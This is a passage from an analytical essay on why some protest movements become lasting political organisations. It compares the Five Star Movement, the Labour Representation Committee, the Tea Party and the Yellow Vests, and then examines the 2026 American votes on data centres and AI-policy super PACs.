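No party had a majority after the 2018 election, and the movement agreed a written contract with the League. The contract included the movement's income benefit for poor households and the League's plans for earlier retirement and tougher immigration rules. Ninety-four per cent of the movement's members who voted online approved it. But the movement's left-leaning supporters shared responsibility for the immigration rules, while its right-leaning supporters could vote for the League instead. At the 2019 European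 election the League doubled its 2018 share to 34 per cent.

In August 2019 the movement asked the Senate to stop a high-speed rail line through the Alps, which many of its early activists had fought for years. The League voted with the opposition to defeat the motion, and its leader, Matteo Salvini, ended the coalition the next day. Within weeks the movement was governing with the Democrats, whom it had attacked for a decade, and 79 per cent of members who voted online approved of that too. Such large majorities may reflect who was still taking part more than they reflect agreement.

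The movement had more trouble keeping its parliamentarians. In February 2021 it joined a government led by Mario Draghi, a former central banker, and expelled more than 30 parliamentarians who refused to support him. In June 2022 Luigi Di Maio, the movement's former leader, left with about 60 others in a dispute over arms for Ukraine. By then the movement had lost about half of its 339 members of parliament elected in 2018. Di Maio's new list won 0.6 per cent of the vote that September. In late 2024 the movement's remaining members voted to describe themselves as "independent progressives" and abolished Grillo's post as guarantor of the movement's rules.

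These splits are better evidence than the fall in votes, because Italian voters may simply have been punishing parties that had governed. The League had never claimed to be neutral between left and right, and its share also fell, to 9 per cent in 2022. The movement's disputes over Draghi and Ukraine arose because its members of parliament had to vote on questions that their old agreement about corrupt politicians did not settle.

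The Greens faced that choice in 1980, before they had any seats in the Bundestag, and lost a faction that few voters followed. The Five Star Movement faced it after nearly 11 million people had voted for it with different expectations. Two parties are too few to establish a general rule about timing, especially since the Greens had to win new voters while Five Star had to keep a third of the electorate. But arguing over a programme early at least lets people know what they are voting for.

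### Alliances that kept to one subject

Some mixed groups have contested elections and lasted. In 1972 environmentalists in the port of Wilhelmshaven joined dissident Social Democratic and Christian Democratic councillors to oppose industry on the coast, including an aluminium works. Their list won four council seats in 1972, four in 1976 and six in 1981. A similar list in Zehlendorf, in West Berlin, grew out of a campaign against a road tunnel under the old village centre. It won six seats on the district assembly in both 1976 and 1979, and was still active in the mid-1980s. Councils also vote on other subjects, but few of those subjects divide people as abortion and NATO did.

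Becker-Schaum notes that when the Wilhelmshaven list joined the Greens, some members refused to follow. The same happened in Darmstadt, where a list against a four-lane road had won five seats. These people had been content to work with one another on a council, so the wider party probably put them off.

A single issue can hold an alliance together for a long time if the threat lasts. At Gorleben, in Lower Saxony, conservative farmers and left-wing activists opposed a nuclear waste site from 1977 until the authorities ruled it out in 2020. The farmers had their own organisation throughout, so they could bring their tractors to a blockade without joining another group. The speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington kept their independence in much the same way.

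Denmark's People's Movement against the EEC used this approach in elections. Founded in 1972, it drew on several parties, from communists to social liberals, and ran only for the European Parliament, so supporters could vote as they liked in Danish elections. It held at least one seat from 1979 to 2019. It still split in the early 1990s, when members who had come to accept Danish membership but opposed closer union formed a separate movement.

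Left and right can also govern together without belonging to the same party. In 2008 Hamburg's Greens, whose predecessors had refused to compromise even with the Social Democrats, signed a coalition agreement with the Christian Democrats. The agreement covered one term, and neither side had to adopt the other's programme. The Greens left the coalition in 2010 and increased their vote at the next election.

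## Which protest movements became lasting political organisations?

In 1900 Britain's trade unions and socialist societies formed an alliance that became the Labour Party. It was like the later alliance in Hamburg, but had no end date. Two later movements, the American Tea Party and the French Yellow Vests, grew much faster and left little organisation behind, although the Tea Party helped to change the Republican Party.

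### The unions and the socialists, 1900

On 27 February 1900, 129 delegates met in London to discuss how to get more supporters of labour into Parliament. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the unions' national body, had called the meeting. The Labour Representation Committee's *Report of the Conference on Labour Representation* (1900) says the delegates represented 568,177 workers. Nearly all of these workers were union members, and many of their leaders supported the Liberal Party. Only about 23,000 belonged to the three socialist organisations: the Independent Labour Party, the Marxist Social Democratic Federation, and the Fabian Society, a small group that favoured gradual reform.

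The Marxists proposed a party based on "a recognition of the class war" and committed to public ownership of industry. James Sexton of the dockers' union said he agreed with the spirit of the proposal and would vote for it anywhere else, but that the attitude behind it had caused more bad feeling in the labour movement than anything else had. A Marxist delegate called such reasoning humbug. Alexander Wilkie of the shipwrights wanted a platform of four or five demands that most workers already supported, with MPs free to vote as they liked on everything else. The delegates preferred Wilkie's proposal by 59 votes to 35.

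Then Keir Hardie of the Independent Labour Party suggested replacing it with an agreement about procedure. Labour MPs would form their own group, decide its policy and work with any party that was helping labour at the time. Each organisation would choose its own candidates, and Labour MPs would not oppose another member organisation's candidate. The delegates passed this unanimously, and Wilkie withdrew his own motion. They had founded an organisation, soon called the Labour Representation Committee, without deciding whether it was socialist. It did not adopt common ownership as an aim until 1918.

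People belonged to the Committee through their union or society. Each organisation paid 10 shillings a year for every 1,000 members, or about an eighth of a penny per person, and covered its own candidates' expenses. One delegate wanted a penny per member and a common fund for candidates, but almost everyone voted against it. Will Thorne of the gas workers doubted that unions could easily raise even the 10 shillings.

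Such low dues could not pay for much, but they got round the free-rider problem. Nobody had to persuade half a million workers to subscribe to a new cause, because each union already collected money from its members and could pay for all of them at once. Unenthusiastic members also had little reason to opt out, since they would have had to persuade their union to leave and would have saved only an eighth of a penny each.

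The rules gave both the unions and the socialists a reason to stay. In a formal vote, each organisation had one vote for every 1,000 members it had paid for, and the Labour Representation Committee's *Report of Committee, 1900-01* (1901) shows that this rule was still in use a year later. At the first conference, the engineers' union had 85 votes and the three socialist organisations had 23 between them, so the unions had little reason to fear a socialist takeover. But the unions gave the socialists five of the 12 seats on the executive committee, far more than their numbers justified. The conference was to meet every February, so a group that lost an argument could try again within a year.

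Despite these rules, the Social Democratic Federation left in 1901 because the other groups would not commit to its kind of socialism, and the Independent Labour Party left in 1932. The organisation survived both departures because the unions, which supplied most of its members and money, stayed.

### The Taff Vale judgment and the Liberals

The TUC's *The Taff Vale decision* describes most unions' early support as "fitful and tepid". In August 1900, railway workers in South Wales went on strike against the Taff Vale Railway Company, which sued their union. Unions had assumed since 1871 that the law protected their funds from such claims. The Court of Appeal sided with the union, but in July 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the company.

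According to Encyclopedia.com's *Taff Vale Case*, the union had to pay £23,000 in damages and £19,000 in costs. It had 54,000 members when the Committee was founded, so its dues to the Committee were £27 a year. The damages and costs together equalled about 1,500 years of those dues.

Any union, socialist or not, could now lose its savings by going on strike, and only Parliament could change the law. Cliff and Gluckstein quote a union leader who said in 1902 that trade unionism had "no refuge except the ballot box". At that year's conference, the Committee had 455,000 members through affiliated unions, up by more than 115,000, according to Labour Uncut's *Labour history uncut* (2012). In Defence of Marxism's *Britain* reports that the total rose to 861,200 within two years.

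The judgment was a sudden shock, like the accident at Three Mile Island, but the unions it affected already had staff, money and members, and there was already a committee for them to join. Even so, it did not persuade every union to join. The Miners' Federation, the largest, kept its alliance with the Liberals until 1909.

In 1903 the Committee's secretary, Ramsay MacDonald, made a secret pact with Herbert Gladstone, the Liberals' chief whip. The Liberals would not stand against Labour in about 30 constituencies, and Labour would avoid harming the Liberals elsewhere. Both wanted to avoid splitting the vote and letting Conservatives win. At Barnard Castle in July 1903, Labour's Arthur Henderson narrowly beat a Conservative and a Liberal with 35.4 per cent of the vote. In 1906, with no Liberal in the race, he won 58.8 per cent. The pact was especially easy to apply in constituencies that elected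 two MPs, because each party could run one candidate.

The Labour Representation Committee won 29 seats in 1906, up from two in 1900. Few of its winning candidates had faced an official Liberal opponent. The Committee then renamed itself the Labour Party, and later that year Parliament passed the Trade Disputes Act, which reversed the Taff Vale judgment.

Unlike the Populists who backed Bryan, Labour's supporters voted for their own party's candidates, who sat in Parliament as a separate group. In 1903, Labour had also created a fund, at a penny per member, to support its MPs, who received no state salary until 1911.

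The unions therefore had something to lose by leaving, even after they had won back their legal protection. They faced a new threat in 1909, when the House of Lords ruled that unions could not spend their money on politics. Parliament let them do so again in 1913, but gave each member the right to opt out of paying. This also settled a disagreement inside the unions, because a Conservative railwayman could now remain a member without funding Labour.

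### How the Tea Party organised

In February 2009 Rick Santelli, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, attacked President Obama's plan to help people with their mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". On 15 April, the deadline for federal tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies across the United States.

*The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Williamson, Skocpol and Coggin, 2011) explained the Tea Party as a combination of local activists, rich Republican funders and conservative media. These media helped people who had never met to act at the same time. Fox News promoted the April rallies, and one of its hosts, Glenn Beck, started his own network of activists.

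Many founders of local groups met at those rallies. The groups gathered in libraries, church basements and the back rooms of restaurants, and usually began meetings with the Pledge of Allegiance. Skocpol and Tervo estimate in *The Tea Party and the Resistance* that there were 2,000 to 3,000 such groups at the peak, in the movement's second year. National organisations such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity offered training, publicity and websites, but very little of their money reached the local groups.

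The partners also had different priorities. The national organisations wanted lower taxes, less regulation and smaller social programmes. Local members generally agreed, but many cared more about restricting immigration and defending conservative Christian values. These differences mattered little at first, because all of them opposed Obama's health care law.

### Using rain to measure a protest

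It is hard to tell whether rallies win votes. A conservative county will probably have both a large Tea Party rally and many Republican voters, even if the rally changes nobody's mind. Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which counties had large rallies.

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties that were about equally likely to have rain in mid-April but had different weather on the day of the 2009 Tea Party rallies. Rain of at least a tenth of an inch roughly halved attendance, so the study could compare smaller and larger rallies in otherwise similar places.

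| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population at the 2009 rally | 0.08 points higher | 0.16% |
| Share of the population at the 2010 rally | 0.07 points higher | 0.07% |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 5.7 points higher | 12% |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of the population | 1.04 points higher | 15% |
| Republican share of the House vote in 2010 | 1.55 points higher | 52% |

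In a county of 100,000 people, rain kept about 82 people away from the rally, and the Republicans received about 1,040 fewer votes 19 months later. That is between 12 and 13 fewer votes for each missing protester, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21.

Madestam and colleagues think the gain of 12 votes per protester came from people who met at the larger rallies, formed groups and spent the next year recruiting neighbours. Places with dry weather for the 2009 rallies also had more local organisers and gave more money to a Tea Party political committee. In 2010, members of Congress from those districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group used to score them.

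The researchers checked whether the rainy counties had already been different, and found that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the study's 2,758 counties are not independent observations. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using rain on other days between 1980 and 2008, and none of those days produced a combined effect as large as the rally day's.

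The study is strong evidence that the rallies helped the Republicans, but weaker evidence of how much. Its estimate of the votes each protester added is less secure than its estimate of the rain's effect. Local newspapers in rainy places published a fifth to a quarter fewer articles about the Tea Party that week, and if coverage won votes regardless of a rally's size, the calculation wrongly attributes those votes to attendance. The researchers also estimate that the rallies brought the Republicans between 3.2 million and 5.8 million extra votes nationally, roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the party's total. That figure assumes that people who would have come in any weather had as much influence as those whom rain kept at home, and the researchers say that a cautious reading of their results gives a much smaller number.

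### The groups disappeared and the party changed

Most local Tea Party groups did not last long after the Republicans gained 63 House seats in 2010. *Threat, Political Integration, and the Disappearance of Local Tea Party Groups* (Rafail and McCarthy, 2023) traces 3,587 of them through websites and newspapers. More than 2,000 were active in 2011 and 2012, but fewer than a tenth showed any sign of activity by the end of 2014. Quartz's *America's Tea Party movement has officially peaked* reports that the share of Americans who identified with the movement fell from 11 to 6 per cent in five years.

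The sociologists Rafail and McCarthy link the decline of local Tea Party groups to the economic recovery, which made members' savings and houses safer. Electing politicians associated with the Tea Party had little effect on whether a local group survived, whereas the antiwar movement's Democratic supporters left when their party won. In *The Tea Party*, the opening chapter of their book, Rafail and McCarthy add that activists lost faith in protest and turned to meetings and book clubs, which drew far less public attention.

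Tea Party supporters had more influence inside the Republican Party, because a small group can decide a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. In June 2014 Eric Cantor, the second most powerful Republican in the House, lost his primary to David Brat, a little-known economics professor with grassroots Tea Party support. Brat won with about 36,000 votes in a district of roughly 750,000 people. Skocpol and Tervo found that local groups were most common in very conservative districts, where Republicans have much more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Pressure from Tea Party supporters had already helped stop an immigration reform bill that the Senate passed in 2013.

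Whether the Tea Party succeeded depends partly on what its members wanted. Rafail and McCarthy saw it mainly as a movement for lower taxes and spending. By that standard it failed, because under Donald Trump the Republicans added heavily to the national debt. When Congress spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic in 2020, the head of Tea Party Patriots told supporters that many of the policies "go against everything we've stood for", but she kept supporting Trump.

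Skocpol disagreed in a 2024 review of the two sociologists' book, *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency*. She argued that local activists had always cared about immigration and cultural change at least as much as spending, and that many stopped meeting because people who shared their views now ran much of the party. The anthropologist William Westermeyer, who had studied groups in North Carolina since 2010, also found that members had become strong Trump supporters, but he did not think this had caused the groups' decline (*Postscript to Local Tea Party Groups and the Vibrancy of the Movement*, 2020).

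Skocpol's view of what local members wanted is more convincing, because she and her colleagues interviewed them. But by Rafail and McCarthy's count, few groups were still active once the Republicans controlled the government, so any members who did care most about the debt had little organised means of holding the party to its promises.

### The Yellow Vests

In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes from the following January, by 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 2.9 cents on petrol. The rise was part of its climate policy, but it fell hardest on people who lived far from work and couldn't commute by train. Priscillia Ludosky, who ran an online cosmetics business near Paris, had already started a petition for lower fuel prices. Éric Drouet, a lorry driver, helped call for roadblocks on 17 November. The protesters wore the high-visibility vests that French drivers must keep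 in their cars. The interior ministry counted about 287,000 people that day, many of them at roundabouts.

About 0.4 per cent of the French population took part in this protest, compared with between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of Americans in the Tea Party's first national protest in April 2009. The size of the first protests therefore cannot explain why the Tea Party had more influence on elections.

The demands soon widened, and by the end of November a list of more than 40 was circulating, including a higher minimum wage, retirement at 60 and an end to homelessness. Many protesters also wanted referendums that citizens could start. People who had argued only about petrol a month earlier could now find something they wanted on the list, but nobody had the authority to decide which demands came first.

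Many Yellow Vests did not want anyone to have that authority, because they thought politicians and union leaders had betrayed them and expected any new leaders to do the same. In late November eight people declared themselves the movement's spokespeople, and others immediately rejected them. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, invited the eight to a meeting on 30 November. Two turned up, and one of them left because the government would not let him broadcast the meeting. Other protesters had threatened some of those invited.

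The government then made concessions without negotiating. On 5 December, 18 days after the first protest, it cancelled the fuel tax rise for 2019. Five days later President Emmanuel Macron promised an extra €100 a month for workers on the minimum wage, tax-free overtime and lower taxes for many pensioners. The package cost about €10 billion, far more than most organised movements win in a month. Being leaderless may have helped the movement at first, since the government had nobody to buy off or blame.

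But nobody could accept the offer or bargain for a better one for the protesters. The Saturday protests continued, but turnout fell to about 66,000 by mid-December and 12,000 on 25 May 2019. The concessions were probably not the only reason, as the weather was cold, Christmas was coming, and violence by protesters and police made the marches frightening.

The European election on 26 May tested whether the movement could win seats, for which a French party needed a list of 79 candidates and 5 per cent of the national vote. Ingrid Levavasseur, a care assistant, announced a list in January but gave up after other Yellow Vests insulted and threatened her. Three days before the deadline, several groups still claimed to have enough candidates, but none had the support of the whole movement, according to The Connexion's *Will gilets jaunes be standing in EU elections*.

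Three lists connected with the Yellow Vests eventually ran in the 2019 European Parliament election. They won 0.6, 0.5 and 0.03 per cent of the vote (Costa, 2019, *Débat : Européennes, mais où sont passés les « gilets jaunes »*). The highest score went to an existing right-wing party that had added Yellow Vests to its name and list. RFI's *French Yellow Vests Has No Seat In European Parliament* (2019) describes Yellow Alliance, led by the singer Francis Lalanne, as the only list made up entirely of Yellow Vests. Together the three lists won just over 1 per cent, far below the 5 per cent needed to win seats, so division alone does not explain the result.

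Costa concludes that journalists and academics had greatly exaggerated the movement's importance, and that it lacked both structure and a credible leader. Costa is right about the structure and leadership, but the claim of exaggeration is less convincing, because many Yellow Vests opposed running any list, and some feared that one would help Macron by splitting the opposition vote. Among voters who felt close to the movement, 44 per cent chose Marine Le Pen's National Rally, which already had candidates, money and a well-known leader. Many of these voters had probably supported the party before.

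### Six conditions compared

The table below compares these three movements with eight others on six conditions that might help a movement last. A rule for disagreement is an agreed way for members to disagree without leaving. A repeated occasion to act is a regular event, such as an election or conference, that gives supporters a reason to return. Electoral rules are favourable if they allow a group of the movement's size to win seats or decide results.

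| Movement | Regular dues | Existing institutions | Rule for disagreement | Repeated occasion to act | Favourable electoral rules | Outside threat | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartists, 1838 | Partly: small subscriptions | Partly: local radical clubs | No | Partly: three petitions | No: few could vote | Yes: poverty, workhouses | Faded after 1848 |
| Anti-Saloon League, 1893 | Yes: monthly pledges | Yes: churches | Yes: one demand only | Yes: elections, local votes | Yes: close two-party races | Partly: saloons | Lasted; declined after 1919 |
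| People's Party, 1892 | Partly: farmers' groups | Partly: failing cooperatives | No | Yes: elections | Partly: joint candidates | Yes: falling prices | Split by 1900 |
| Labour Representation Committee, 1900 | Yes: paid by unions | Yes: unions | Yes: federal structure | Yes: conferences, elections | Partly: pact with Liberals | Yes: Taff Vale | Became a major party |
| Clamshell Alliance, 1976 | No | Partly: local groups | No: consensus failed | Partly: occupations | Not relevant | Yes: a reactor | Split in 1979 |
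| German Greens, 1980 | Yes: members' dues, public money | Partly: citizens' initiatives | Partly: state branches decide | Yes: elections | Yes: proportional, above 5% | Yes: reactors, missiles | Lasted; lost conservatives |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | No: mostly donations | Yes: churches, peace groups | Partly: one short text | Partly: local referendums | Partly: non-binding votes | Yes, until talks resumed | Merged in 1987 |
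| Iraq antiwar movement, 2000s | No: mostly donations | Partly: peace groups, unions | Partly: loose coalition | Partly: marches | No: two main parties | Yes, less so after 2008 | Shrank to a few small groups |
| Tea Party, 2009 | No: donors, collections | Partly: party, media | Partly: independent groups | Yes: primaries | Yes: low-turnout primaries | Yes: recession, Obama | Groups vanished; party changed |
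| Five Star Movement, 2009 | No: free to join | No | Partly: online votes | Yes: elections | Yes: largely proportional | Partly: distrust of politicians | Lasted; moved left and shrank |
| Yellow Vests, 2018 | No | No | No | Yes: every Saturday | Partly: proportional, above 5% | Yes: fuel tax | Faded in 2019 |

Every row has at least a partial outside threat, so such threats help explain why movements start but not which ones last. How long the threat remains may matter more. Parliament took more than five years to reverse the Taff Vale judgment, which gave unions time to affiliate, hold conferences and elect MPs. Macron withdrew the fuel tax before the Yellow Vests had agreed on anything else.

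All four organisations that lasted (the Anti-Saloon League, Labour, the Greens and Five Star) had repeated occasions to act, but so did the Populists, the Tea Party and the Yellow Vests. Some of these occasions were more useful than others. Labour's supporters could settle a question at a conference or win a seat at an election, whereas Yellow Vests who protested on a tenth Saturday were doing much the same thing as on the first.

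Movements built on existing institutions tend to have regular dues, because a union or church can collect money from people who already belong to it. Skocpol and Tervo note that American civic life once relied heavily on federations with local chapters and paying members, but shifted after the 1960s towards professional organisations funded by wealthy donors. A donor can start a campaign faster than a federation can, but when the donor loses interest, a local group with no other income may have to close.

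A protest movement does not need dues or old institutions to become a lasting political organisation. Five Star had neither and still became Italy's largest party. The Chartists, few of whom could vote, collected subscriptions, but these were not enough to make their movement last.

A rule for handling disagreement seems to be the most useful condition that a movement can choose for itself. All four lasting organisations had at least a partial one, while the Populists, the Clamshell Alliance and the Yellow Vests broke up or faded partly because they had no accepted way to settle an argument. Labour linked its rules to its dues by giving votes to the organisations that paid, and it let those that were outvoted keep their own candidates and beliefs.

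This judgement calls for caution, because an organisation's rules are easily seen as good once it is known to have survived. If Labour had split in 1903, historians might now describe its federal structure as a failure to agree. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, the six could combine in 64 ways, and the table has only 11 movements.

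Most histories, like the table, also focus on movements that survived or at least became famous, whereas Gamson drew a random sample. If 80 per cent of lasting organisations collected dues, that would be little evidence that dues help organisations last if 80 per cent of forgotten ones had collected them too. This is harder to check because forgotten organisations leave fewer records.

A history of Labour's success can leave out the predecessors that failed. The Labour Representation League, founded in 1869, ran 12 candidates in the 1874 general election. In 1886 the TUC set up another body to elect working men, which became the Labour Electoral Association. Both could appeal to existing unions and fight regular elections, but neither lasted until the conference of 1900. The Labour Representation Committee might also have failed if the House of Lords had agreed with the Court of Appeal about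 Taff Vale.

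## What did the 2026 American elections show about the AI opposition?

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress, most of their governors and thousands of state legislators. Some towns and counties also voted directly on data centres. Those votes are better evidence of opinion on data centres than the candidate races, because a vote for a governor also reflects views on prices, immigration and Donald Trump.

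### The local votes

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters turned down four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for several kinds of development, including data centres. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials can ignore their results.

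Other totals are also in circulation, mainly because some of them cover the whole year.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 40 of 41, in ten states | Measures on 3 November |
| 46 of 47 | The same 41, plus six earlier in 2026 that all went against data centres |
| 44 of 47 | Apparently the same 47, with a different result |
| 50, in thirteen states | The 47, plus three votes due in December |

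The count of thirteen states comes from *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's summary of Ballotpedia's figures. It includes Michigan and New Hampshire, which had voted earlier in the year, and Arkansas, where Clarksville had scheduled two votes for December. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) uses the same number for election night, when only ten states voted on data centres.

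The figure of 44 comes from *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). The article also reports that all but one of the 47 measures passed, with eight still being counted, and calls them all moratoriums, although many were zoning decisions or advisory questions. A few days later, McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, put the total at 46 of 47. This total is more reliable because it matches the detailed list. McCauley also found a fourth December vote, in Hollis, Maine.

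About 266,000 people voted on these measures, and 77 per cent of them favoured restrictions, by Slade and colleagues' count. That is a tiny part of the electorate, since more than 100 million Americans voted in both of the previous two midterms. The towns were also not a random sample. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, and a town where people can collect enough signatures already has an organised opposition. But this bias may be small, because 77 per cent is not far above the 71 per cent of Americans who told Gallup in March that they opposed a local data centre. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports an October poll in which 71 per cent of respondents in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

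### Conserve Ohio

No state held a statewide vote on data centres. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the power used by 18,000 homes. They did not get the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July, so they are now aiming for the November 2027 ballot.

Ohio's campaigners did much better in individual towns. Conserve Ohio, which Ruddock describes as a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported campaigns in ten cities and villages to write limits on very large data centres into their charters, and all ten succeeded. A charter is a town's basic law, and in Ohio only the voters can amend it, so a new council cannot lift the limits by itself. Jessica Baker, a co-founder, said the measures had won more than 70 per cent of the vote in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton.

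Margins like these usually need support from both parties. If 45 per cent of a town's voters are Democrats and all of them vote for the restriction, it still needs nearly half of the other voters (25 of the remaining 55 percentage points) to reach 70 per cent.

The Anti-Saloon League, which also began in Ohio, used local votes in much the same way. Conserve Ohio's supporters have so far had to agree only on the text of a charter amendment, not on a state law, which might also have to settle who pays for new power lines or whether data centres should use union labour.

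### Governors and utility regulators

Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press (AP) had called, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. These Data Center Watch figures appear in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), a reprint of an AP report. The figure for bans or moratoriums is more informative, because supporting regulation commits a governor to very little, and OpenAI itself asked for "clear rules" two days after the election.

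Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised data centre moratoriums. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wanted a pause until the legislature could pass restrictions. The Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, had encouraged data centres to come to Texas but had already stopped new ones from connecting to the grid during an energy audit.

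In Wisconsin, a Republican pushed his Democratic opponent, David Crowley, into a tougher position on data centres. Crowley had opposed any moratorium, but after the Republican took a harder line, he called for one and for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and won. The Anti-Saloon League tried to create this kind of competition between the parties.

Voters in Georgia also gave Democrats control of the Public Service Commission, the five-member body that regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Democrats had won two seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centres on household bills was a major issue, and in 2026 they kept both and won a third. The commission cannot regulate AI models, but it can affect how much of the cost of powering data centres reaches other customers, so the change in control may help people worried about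 their bills more than a governor's statement would.

### What the super PACs spent and won

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Four super PAC networks spent money on AI policy, and three of them wanted tougher rules.

| Network | Backers | Aim | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation; a national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
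| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier AI developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | Make AI money a political liability | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Apparently Democratic donors; a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps to lead it | The same | All six of its targets lost |

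Supporters of tougher rules outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. Public First almost certainly supplied most of the larger sum, since it spent about $15 million on one primary. These totals cover only the groups' reported spending for or against candidates up to 6 November. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Leading the Future started with about $100 million in 2025 and finished with just over $20 million, so much of its money went to things outside these totals. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

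The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future, which is funded by AI industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The industry's money helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

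In November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Press reports put the amount at $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

Public First's record makes it doubtful that AI policy decided many of these races. It supported candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards, and Gage lists four Democrats among them who won and four Republicans who lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safeguards, the Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposite sides, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won.

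Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, the exception among the Republicans Public First backed, won even though an advertisement had attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, includes this advertisement among its examples of Democrats' messages on the subject. So one part of the AI opposition was paying to re-elect a senator whom another part wanted to remove for being too friendly to the industry.

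The two populist groups report 11 wins in 11 attempts, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed only ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90 per cent chance of losing without the advertisements, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time. The real chance would be higher, because a national swing affects many races at once. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and the swing to his party cannot explain his defeat.

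Win rates can also overstate the influence of industry money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that boasted of a success rate of about 92 per cent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise won mostly in safe seats, where its money could earn the winner's gratitude but probably didn't decide the result.

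### Did AI help to cause the Democratic victory?

Democrats took control of Congress and flipped more than 40 seats in the House. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. A result this broad needs a national explanation, and Ruddock mentions several: grocery and petrol prices, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers.

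Democratic campaigns thought attacking the technology industry would help them. Tech Oversight counted advertisements attacking the industry in 136 federal and governors' races, whereas it had found only two that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. According to figures in the AP report, campaigns at all levels spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one.

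This is good evidence that opposing data centres was popular, but not that it decided the election. The most common approach in Tech Oversight's sample was to connect technology companies with the cost of living or corruption, which were already the Democrats' main subjects. An advertisement that blamed a data centre for high electricity bills might have won votes because of anger about the bills rather than opposition to the data centre.

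In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to a Politico report that Gage cites. But AP reported that data centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Both findings can be right, because a voter can call prices, health care, immigration and data centres all major factors but can rank only a few issues at the top.

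The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it cannot show how many voters had AI itself in mind. And voters can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who hates the local data centre might have told NBC that it was crucial, but would have voted for the same candidate without it.

A better test would compare similar districts with and without a proposed data centre, as the Tea Party study compared rainy and dry counties. If the Democrats gained more where residents faced a data centre, after allowing for how those places had voted before, that would be evidence that the issue itself won them votes. The local ballot measures cannot show this, but they make it easier to separate views on data centres from party loyalty, since a Republican could vote for a Republican governor and against a data centre on the same day.

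### Is there a mandate on frontier AI?

Some critics of the industry saw the results as a broad verdict against it. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, listed AI, data centres and technology oligarchs among the biggest losers and described people as angry and united. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that voters' concerns included energy bills, health, the environment and the technology industry's power. She thinks blocking data centres gave people a tangible way to resist that power.

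The votes were about data centers and don't show whether voters oppose the development of more powerful AI. None of the 41 measures addressed whether companies should stop training more powerful models, test them before release or be liable for the harm they do. The concerns Trapnell lists are water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, likewise mentions energy bills, land use and local control. A voter in Granville could support a ban while using a chatbot every day and wanting it to improve.

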